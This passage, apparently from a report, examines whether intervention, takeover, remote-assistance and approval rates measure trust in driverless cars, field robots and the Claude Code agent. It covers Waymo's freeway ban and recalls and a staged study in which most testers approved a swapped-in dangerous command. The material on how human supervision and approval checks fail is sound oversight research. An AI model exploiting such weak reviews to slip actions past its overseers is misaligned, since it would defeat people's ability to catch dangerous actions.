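Waymo makes a similar adjustment when it compares its driverless cars with human drivers. Waymo estimates that people have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the human average depends heavily on where the miles are driven. Waymo therefore gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas its cars use most. Crashes are also more common late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

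Reweighting also makes the result depend heavily on the scarcest data. Y's four interventions on hard roads account for about 65% of its reweighted rate, though they come from 1% of its miles. If the two systems were equally good on hard roads, Y would still have at least four of the 24 interventions there about 17% of the time. The overall figures are misleading either way, but 1,000 miles on hard roads are too few to show that Y is the worse system.

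### Takeovers and failures in the same situation

The mix of situations causes the same problem when people use the rate to measure trust. Suppose two safety drivers each pass through 1,000 ordinary junctions and 20 lane closures where workers direct traffic by hand. The car handles the junctions well but the closures badly.

| | Encounters | Chance that the car fails if left alone | Takeovers by driver A | Takeovers by driver B |
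|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junctions | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0 | 19 |
| Closures with hand signals | 20 | 30% | 20 | 1 |

Both drivers take over 20 times in the same distance. If the threshold for taking over is a 0.1% chance of failure, as in the earlier example of the parked van, driver A makes the right choice at every encounter. Driver B takes over at junctions where the car hardly ever needs help and leaves 19 closures to the car, which will mishandle about six of them. Her record would fit someone who looks up occasionally and takes over if something worries her. An analyst with only the overall rate cannot distinguish her from driver A, who knows exactly what the car can do.

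A better test of calibration compares how often the supervisor intervenes in each class of situation with how often the system would fail there. The intervention rate should rise with the failure rate but should not equal it. If driver A took over at only 30% of closures and could not tell in advance which ones the car would mishandle, she would leave 70% of its failures there uncorrected.

She may be able to tell which closures the car will fail at, though. Perhaps it fails only where the cones leave a gap wide enough to drive through, and she takes over at those closures and no others. Her 30% takeover rate would then reflect perfect supervision, but to see this the analyst would need to count closures with such gaps separately from the rest.

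The analyst has to estimate the failure probabilities from a source other than the operator's takeovers, such as replays or staged trials. Otherwise, the analyst would be checking the operator's judgement against itself.

### Who decides what counts as hard

The way the classes are defined can introduce the same circularity. If a company labels a street "hard" because its drivers keep taking over there, one nervous driver can cause an easy street to be labeled hard, and her takeovers will then look justified. Whoever defines the classes should use features observable before the takeover and settle the definitions before looking at the log.

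The campus study by Paz and colleagues used a rule of this kind to sort roads into four types: freeways, regular roads with defined lanes and rights of way, "dynamic" roads such as alleys and walkways, and private development sites. Anyone with a map could apply the rule without knowing where the safety driver had stepped in. The team recommended a separate benchmark for each type, but published only the length of each type on its routes, not the intervention rates. Road type is also a crude guide to difficulty, since the same walkway is much harder to drive along when a lecture has just ended.

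The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) provides a vocabulary for describing a design domain by its scenery, its environmental conditions and the things that move in it. Two companies can use it to describe a wet, unlit roadworks site in the same terms, but someone still has to decide which combinations of these features count as hard.

At present the company usually classifies the situations, and it has both the recordings and an interest in the result. The classification would be more credible if a regulator published the definitions, the company applied them to its logs, and outside coders checked a sample of recordings with the takeovers cut out. The classes also need to be broad enough to contain some data. A class as narrow as "closure at night, in rain, with a gap in the cones" may describe the danger exactly but cover only two events a year.

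Crash counts sorted by type do not show how often a system fails in each kind of situation. Waymo divides crashes into 11 types and finds large differences between them. Through June 2026, its driverless cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. For injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of 48%. The company's average reduction was 82%. But nobody has counted how many intersections the cars crossed or how many people drove close behind them, so these figures do not give the chance of failure per encounter.

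### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Dividing the data into classes leaves fewer events in each. The 68% reduction in crashes that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo was an average over four cities. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Austin was the only city where Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers'. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo itself reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin through June 2026. Both results could be right, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, but chance could also explain the higher rate in the earlier study if Austin contributed few of the miles.

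The class that matters most may contain no failures at all. Suppose a car has passed *n* closures without a failure and has the same chance *p* of failing at each. If the closures are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

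When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the *rule of three*. A car with 100 clean encounters could plausibly still fail 3% of the time. The rule gives a one-sided 95% bound. The two-sided intervals used for the California figures would put the upper limit at about 3.7/*n*, but the lower limit is always zero when there are no failures.

To show that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 hard situations, a company needs the car to handle about 3,000 of them without a failure. If a hard situation arises every 5,000 miles, the car must drive about 15 million miles. With one failure along the way, it would need about 24 million. Waymo drove about 3.3 million test miles with a safety driver in California in the last full reporting year. At that pace, 15 million miles would take about four and a half years.

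Regulators ask for far less driving than this. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the state's new rules require 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles. In 50,000 miles, a car would meet ten situations of a kind that arises every 5,000 miles. If it handled all ten, its chance of failing at the next could still be as high as 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, but the approximation is poor for so few encounters.) Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each phase, or 100 encounters, which lowers the bound to 3%. The mileage can show that a vehicle drives competently on ordinary days, but the regulator needs other evidence for rare situations.

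Supervised miles provide even less evidence when the supervisor is careful, because taking over in hard situations protects the public but keeps the company from seeing what its car would have done. Driver A takes over at every closure, so none of her 20 encounters shows whether the car could have gotten through on its own. The company can replay the encounters in simulation, but the strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the simulator is.

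Learning about the supervisor takes even longer. If a hard situation arises every 5,000 miles and the car fails in one of every 1,000 such situations, it fails about once every 5 million miles. To show that supervisors miss fewer than 10% of failures, the company would need to see them catch about 30 in a row, which would take 150 million miles. No supervised test programme described here comes near that distance. When a car fails this rarely, the company can't learn from ordinary driving within a useful time whether supervisors trust it too much.

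### The 275 million miles

Deaths are rarer than most hard situations. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the US rate at the time, 1.09 crash deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The mileage comes from dividing three by that rate.

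For years, the figure of 275 million miles was used to argue that road testing could not settle the question. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the 20 million miles that Waymo said it had driven by then. But Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the company's safety page gives 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the cars will have passed 275 million in July.

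Passing the test requires covering the distance without a death, and one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths and says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its percentages imply about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. That is strong evidence of fewer severe crashes, but it does not show how many people died.

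The roads differ too. Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for the whole country, including freeways and rural highways. Waymo's crash comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas, so even 275 million miles on such streets without a death would be weak evidence of safety on a freeway at night.

Software updates cause the same problem here as for intervention rates, and Jackson and colleagues argue that any change to the code invalidates the earlier mileage. Waymo pools miles from all versions of its software and replies that safety researchers commonly do this, even combining data from different manufacturers when they evaluate a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for finding out whether Waymo's cars have crashed less than people so far, but less reasonable for judging the latest version. Most of an old version's ability probably carries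 over to the next, so the earlier miles are some evidence about the new version, but there is no formula for how much weight to give them.

### Getting evidence faster than the road provides it

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, engineers who work on testing automated vehicles, call the underlying problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Dangerous events are so rare in ordinary driving that nearly all of the data contain no information about them. This slows training as well as testing, because hardly any of the examples a system learns from show the situations it most needs to learn. The problem also gets worse as the car improves, because its remaining failures become rarer and harder to find.

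Developers have several ways to shorten the wait. Each replaces some of the missing miles with an assumption.

| Method | What the analyst has to assume | What it can show about trust |
|---|---|---|
| Staged scenarios | The staged situations resemble real ones and differ enough from each other | How supervisors respond, if they are present and do not expect the test |
| Simulation weighted towards rare events | The analyst knows how often each situation arises, and the simulated road users behave realistically | Nothing without a human supervisor |
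| Conservative Bayesian inference | Evidence from outside the road test justifies some confidence in the car | Nothing directly |

A crew could stage a lane closure on a closed track and drive a car through it 30 times a day, reaching 3,000 encounters in 100 working days. But the rule of three assumes independent trials, and 3,000 passes through the same closure provide little more information than one. The crew therefore has to vary the layout, the light, the signs and the workers' behaviour, and base those variations on real closures. Engineers who have seen the track may also tune the car to it without meaning to, and the test will then overstate how well the car copes elsewhere.

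*Weighted simulation.* A simulator can make rare situations common and then correct for having done so, a technique called *importance sampling*. Each simulated failure counts in proportion to how often its situation arises in reality:

weight = frequency on the road / frequency in the simulation

Suppose closures arise once every 5,000 miles on the road and once every mile in the simulator, so each simulated failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If the car fails 50 times in 100,000 simulated miles, the weighted total is 0.01 failures, or one every 10 million miles. Ordinary driving would take 500 million miles to produce the same 50 failures. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng, Liu and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method, training the surrounding simulated vehicles to create dangerous moments. They found that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

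The weights are only as accurate as the analyst's knowledge of how often each situation occurs on real roads. If the company estimated the frequency of closures from four in 20,000 miles, the true frequency could be anywhere from about one every 2,000 miles to one every 18,000, and the estimated failure rate would be uncertain by the same ninefold range. Importance sampling can be very efficient for dangers that engineers already know about, but it leaves out any situation that nobody thought to put in the simulator.

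Simulation of this kind cannot measure trust, because nobody is supervising the system. It can provide the chance of failure in each class of situation, but judging whether trust is calibrated requires comparing that chance with data from human supervisors.

Putting a person in the simulator does not solve the problem, because the weights work only if the response to a closure is the same whether the last one came a minute or a month ago. A given version of the software meets this condition, but supervisors come to expect closures that are this common, just as they come to expect frequently staged failures.

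Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues start instead with whatever confidence the car's design and earlier testing can justify, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, which says how likely every possible failure rate was before the test, and few engineers could defend one. The conservative method needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 hard situations". It then gives the least favourable result from all the prior distributions consistent with that statement.

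In a simple version, let θ be the prior confidence that the chance of failure is no more than ε, and let *p* be the less demanding bound that the company wants to prove. After *n* clean encounters, the least favourable distribution puts the good cars at exactly ε and all the others just above *p*. The odds that the car meets the bound are then

[θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε) / (1 − *p*)]ⁿ

The table shows how many clean encounters the company needs to be 95% confident that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 hard situations, when ε is one in 10,000 and a hard situation arises once every 5,000 miles.

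| Prior confidence that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 | Clean encounters needed | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 4.1 million |
| 50% | 3,270 | 16.3 million |
| 10% | 5,710 | 28.5 million |

With strong prior evidence, the method requires about a quarter of the 15 million miles that the rule of three requires. With weak prior evidence, it requires more driving than the rule, so a company cannot rely on it to reduce the distance. In this simple version, a single failure also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the least favourable distribution is then one in which every good car is perfect, and a perfect car would not have failed. To avoid this, the analyst has to assume that no car's chance of failure is below some minimum.

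If the 90% is only the engineers' opinion, their optimism reduces the number of test miles the method requires. Jackson and colleagues propose a design that could provide better grounds for the figure. A small program, simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically, checks each action before the car carries it out. The main software must provide evidence for every proposed action, such as laser readings showing that the path ahead is clear, and the checker blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. The checker does not become complacent as a human supervisor can, and the team wants it to match a good supervisor in intervening only when necessary and catching real dangers across typical conditions.

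The team's worked example uses laser readings to show that no object above a certain size blocks the road. A lane closure shows the limits of this approach. The closed lane may be completely empty behind its row of cones, so a car about to enter it could produce excellent evidence that its path was clear.

### Waymo's removal from California's freeways

Waymo's cars met this situation repeatedly in 2026. Waymo reports that, over 271.3 million miles, they had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than human drivers in the same areas. But on 11 November, the California DMV barred them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

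Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two incidents the department cited. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every city where it had been doing so.

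Waymo had already tried to fix the problem once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, lists 13 earlier entries into construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix on two days in April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo blamed software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. The Burlingame incident happened 19 weeks later.

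The crash average could not have warned of any of this. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, so even a crash rate that included freeways would not have counted them. The department was acting on the danger to the people working behind the cones, which is reasonable for a regulator to do before anyone is hurt. Its decision does not contradict the 82% figure, which describes other roads and a different outcome.

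Potter quotes a Waymo statement that called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is probably true per mile, but the number of closures the cars met is a more useful denominator, and Waymo has not published it. Sixteen entries would be a failure rate of 1.6% if the cars had met 1,000 closures, and 16% if they had met 100.

All the cars run similar software, so if one misreads a closure, the next car to arrive is likely to do the same. Seven cars entered on a single day in May. An analyst should therefore count each closure as one trial, so 3,000 clean passes through 30 closures would be 30 trials. This also makes a repair hard to verify. If the old software had entered 1% of closures, Waymo would have needed about 300 different closures without an entry to show that the new version was better. A few weeks without an entry after an update may not include that many closures.

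A similar sequence occurred with school buses, which most cars also rarely encounter. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

Supervised driving did not prevent the freeway problem either. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The problem may have persisted because the cars met few closures in that time, or because their safety drivers saw cones ahead and took over before the cars could make a mistake. Nobody outside the company can tell which without a record of every closure and what the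 driver did there.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes and another for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports 4,488 recalled cars in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals but was still working on the one for closed lanes.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. An overall average can't satisfy this requirement because it concerns specific kinds of situations. Waymo is meanwhile testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars. If the specialists take over whenever they see cones, as careful supervisors should, Waymo will have to replay those takeovers to find out whether the cars would have stayed out of the closed lanes.

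## Intervention measures for remote support, robots and software agents

Waymo's freeway test cars carry specialists who can take over the driving, but most driverless taxis carry nobody who can. When a taxi's software can't interpret a scene, it asks a remote worker for help, who may be on another continent. The number of requests depends mainly on how cautious engineers have made the software, and hardly at all on how much anyone trusts the car.

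### Cars that ask for help

In *remote assistance*, a person gives the car information or advice and the software decides whether to act on it, while in *remote driving* the person controls the car's movement directly. Aurora (2026) told US senator Edward Markey, who was investigating both practices, that its driverless trucks allow only assistance. If nobody answers a request, the truck has to get to a safe state on its own, for example by pulling off the freeway.

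Suppose a driverless taxi stops behind a van and sends a request to a remote assistant to find out whether the van is double-parked or waiting in traffic. The software may work out the answer before the assistant replies, or the assistant may confirm what the car was about to do or suggest a path it had not planned. Each of these cases counts as one request, but only the suggested path changes what the car does. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

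A safety driver has to judge whether the risk of a failure justifies taking over. In a driverless car, engineers build a similar judgement into the software when they set how confident it must be to proceed without requesting remote help. If they raised that threshold from 80% to 95% for its assessment of a van, for example, requests would rise even though the car drove no worse. A low request count is also ambiguous, because the car may seldom need help or may fail to detect when it does.

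Asking for help does not guarantee a good outcome. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A count of requests would still include this one as answered. Waymo says its software can reject bad suggestions, so in this case the software wrongly relied on a person.

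### What the companies disclosed

Markey asked seven companies how often remote assistance happened per mile or per trip, and what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan. His office reported at the end of March 2026 that all seven had refused to disclose the frequency. The table shows what six of them wrote in their letters to him.

| Company | How often remote assistance happens | Remote driving |
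|---|---|---|
| Aurora | "Varies" | Impossible by design |
| May Mobility | Confidential | Impossible by design |
| Motional | No rate, only a change in the kinds of request | Impossible by design |
| Nuro | No figure | Assistants do not drive the cars |
| Tesla | No figure | A last resort in rare cases, at up to 10 miles an hour |
| Waymo | Falling per mile, but no figure | None, though staff can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder; never used outside training |

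Senator Edward J. Markey asked Waymo for the raw number of requests and the share that changed the car's plan, but Waymo gave neither. It argued that the raw number is not material to judging its system, which is fair because most requests need no answer. That objection does not apply to the share, which would leave those requests out. May Mobility said that companies' figures are not comparable because nobody has standardised them, which is a good reason to agree on a definition. Markey's office has promised a bill with reporting requirements.

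Motional came closest to publishing a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Because these figures are shares, they do not show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

Waymo's staffing figures set a loose upper limit on how often its cars get help from remote assistants. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is at most about 11 seconds of an assistant's time per mile. If an average request took 30 seconds, the assistants could answer no more than one every three miles. The actual rate could be almost anything below that limit. For example, if the assistants were busy for only a tenth of their shifts, they would answer one request every 28 miles.

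Tesla's remote driving is the closest equivalent to a safety driver's takeover, because a person controls the car. Operators are allowed to do it only after trying every other option, so a simple count would show how often the software had left a car stuck. California's new immobilization reports cover driverless cars that someone has to retrieve or drive, but they would not include the service Tesla described, which is in Texas.

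### Following a robot through a forest

Robots that work outdoors often have a supervisor close by. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues tested a four-legged robot that walks through woodland and measures the trees. The team sent it on 16 missions in Finland, Switzerland and the UK. A safety operator followed with a remote control and stepped in to prevent collisions or get the robot out of dead ends.

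The operators reacted differently, so the team counted all commands within a 10-second window as one intervention. Three quick steering commands around a fallen branch count once, as does one long command. This partly corrects for differences in how operators steer after stepping in, but not for differences in when they step in. An operator who steps in because they doubt that the robot can cross a patch of brambles still adds to the count.

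| Mission | Distance walked (metres) | Interventions | Mean distance between interventions (metres) | Mean time between interventions (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, first | 270 | 2 | 85 | 176 |
| Finland, second | 234 | 0 | 234 | 432 |
| Forest of Dean, winter | 665 | 8 | 66 | 128 |
| Wytham Woods, summer (range of five missions) | 82 to 197 | 3 to 7 | 16 to 34 | 45 to 102 |
| Switzerland, first | 287 | 7 | 30 | 89 |
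| Switzerland, third | 152 | 0 | 152 | 462 |

These means are the average lengths of the stretches that the robot walked by itself. Two interventions divide a mission into three stretches, which gives the first Finnish mission a mean of 85 metres. Most of the car figures are instead calculated by dividing the autonomous distance by the number of interventions, which would give 127 metres here. When a mission has no interventions, its mean is its whole length. The means of 234 metres in Finland and 152 in Switzerland were therefore limited by the lengths of the missions, and either could have been much higher on a longer route.

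The 16 missions covered about 4.1 kilometres in total, including short distances under manual control, with 67 interventions, or one every 62 metres. Interventions were most frequent in the summer undergrowth at Wytham Woods, but the team had also changed the robot's leg-control software. Mattamala and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim specific progress because both the system and the forests changed. It is also unknown how much the operators changed. In Switzerland, the robot needed seven interventions on the first day and only one across three missions on the second. The second day's plot was smaller, but the operator may also have learned what the robot could handle.

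The team also plotted the distribution of the interventions and the gaps between them. Most interventions lasted under 20 seconds or moved the robot less than 5 metres. A few were much longer, and the team had to end one mission early because the robot got stuck in a bog. The team describes the gaps as Poisson-distributed, which is doubtful because it also observed that operators intervened more often in some parts of a mission than in others. The plot of the gaps also leaves out missions with no interventions, and so omits some of the longest stretches without one. An engineer can still learn more from the plots than from the mean, which combines problems as different as freeing a robot from a bog and nudging it round a bush.

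### Counting by a fixed rule

An indoor test can leave much less to the operator. In *Habilis-β*, Tommoro Robotics (2026) tested control software on a humanoid robot that took an item from each of two bins and dropped both into a box moving along a conveyor. The robot repeated this for an hour. If it did not finish a cycle within a time limit, the operator recorded a timeout and reset it. The operator could also abort a cycle, for example with an emergency stop, if the robot needed outside help. Timeouts and aborts both counted as interventions.

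The company compared Habilis-β with two versions of π0.5, an existing robot-control model. It trained one version in the standard way and the other on the kind of data it used for Habilis-β, which included long recordings of people repeating the task without a reset. The numbers of interventions below are calculated from the published means.

| Software | Tasks completed in an hour | Interventions | Mean seconds between interventions | Attempts that succeeded |
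|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β | 124 | 26 | 137.4 | 82.7% |
| π0.5, new training data | 79 | 38 | 94.6 | 67.5% |
| π0.5, standard training | 19 | 78 | 46.1 | 19.6% |

Habilis-β went three times as long between interventions as the standard π0.5, but π0.5's own time doubled when it was retrained on the new data. The remaining difference, 26 interventions against 38, could be due to chance if each model was tested for only one hour. Counting attempts gives stronger evidence, because Habilis-β needed help in 26 of 150 attempts and the retrained π0.5 in 38 of 117, a difference unlikely to be due to chance if the attempts are independent.

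Mean time between interventions is a poor measure here because a faster robot makes more attempts per hour. After the company sped up the movements in the training data, Habilis-β went from 251 to 573 completed tasks an hour in simulation. Its success rate rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, yet its mean time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39. The time limits also raise the worst scores. A competing model that succeeded in only 0.5% of its simulated attempts still averaged 20.4 seconds between interventions, because the limits for the three tasks were 15, 15 and 30 seconds.

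When operators intervene according to a fixed rule, the intervention rate doesn't depend on how much they trust the robot. In the formula r = λh + f, if the rule defines which situations need an intervention and the operator always follows it, the share caught (*h*) is 1 and the rate of unneeded interventions (*f*) is zero. An operator who trusts the robot will therefore record the same timeouts as one who expects it to fail, which makes the rate fairer for comparing robots. Aborts still depend partly on the operator's judgement, because a nervous operator may stop a cycle that the robot would have finished. The company logged aborts separately from timeouts, so an analyst could check whether some operators abort more than others.

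Rules for counting interventions can differ so much that the results are not comparable. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot test cell that judges each attempt and resets the scene automatically. It calls a person only if repeated resets or motor restarts fail, which happened three times in 24 hours, or once every eight hours on average, compared with about once every two minutes for Habilis-β. But the test cell doesn't count a failed task as an intervention, so the robot could fail every attempt without triggering one.

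### Approving and interrupting a software agent

Users can supervise a software agent by approving each action, or by letting it work and interrupting if they see something wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the company's own usage data from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

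Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, before that threshold fell somewhat. Turn length did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust among heavy users was one of several causes of the rise. More ambitious tasks would also lengthen turns, and a faster model would shorten them. A short turn may simply mean that the agent finished a small job.

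Experienced users approve the agent's actions automatically more often than beginners do, which suggests more trust, but they also interrupt it more often, which suggests less. Anthropic's explanation is that the two groups supervise the agent differently. A beginner who sees that the agent is about to delete the wrong file can refuse permission, while an experienced user with automatic approval on has to interrupt the agent to stop the same deletion. Only the experienced user's action adds to the interruption rate, even though both users had the same doubt.

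This is plausible, but the two trends do not prove it, because they are averages over all users and the people who approve automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40% of experienced users' turns run on automatic approval, and users never interrupt those turns but interrupt 15% of the rest. The overall rate would still be 9%, even if nobody watched the automatic sessions. A better test would follow the same users over time and compare how often they interrupt with automatic approval on and off.

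The experienced group were also unusually heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day. They may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer beginners towards approving each action.

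Exposure could also explain the rise in interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which an expert's prompt led to about 12 actions and a novice's to about five. If those figures applied to the experienced and new users in the February study, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. The rate per action would have fallen even though the rate per turn nearly doubled. This calculation is only illustrative, because the later study judged expertise by the user's knowledge of the task, not by time spent with the agent. The later study does support the claim that skilled people delegate more, since experts' prompts led to more actions in every kind of work.

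Users' reasons for interrupting further weaken the link between interruption and distrust. According to the agent's own classification, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they wanted. For example, a user might interrupt an agent she trusts because she remembers partway through the task that her company uses a different database.

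Agents also stop on their own to ask questions, much as driverless cars do. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. If Anthropic trained it to ask more, users would probably interrupt it less without trusting it any more.

### Approving the wrong command

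Approval rates are no easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. As a measure of trust, approval would indicate almost total trust in the agent's actions and fairly weak trust in its plans. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most commands are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

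The 97% also covers only requests that users still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions that control a computer). Users' decisions to turn off these requests show the most trust, but the 97% doesn't include them.

To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic staged a failure. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with the agent, and once in each session replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. In an ordinary log, the other 910 testers' approvals would look the same as approvals of safe commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after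 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, so developers would probably be more careful with their own code. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more alert. The decline over a session looks like habit, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check. Despite these limitations, so few testers refused that a high approval rate is not evidence of careful review.

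The automated check became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, except for users who had chosen another setting. Sessions without manual approval will be more common whether or not users trust the agent more. Anyone who extends the February figures will have to separate users who chose to stop approving each action from those who never changed the default.
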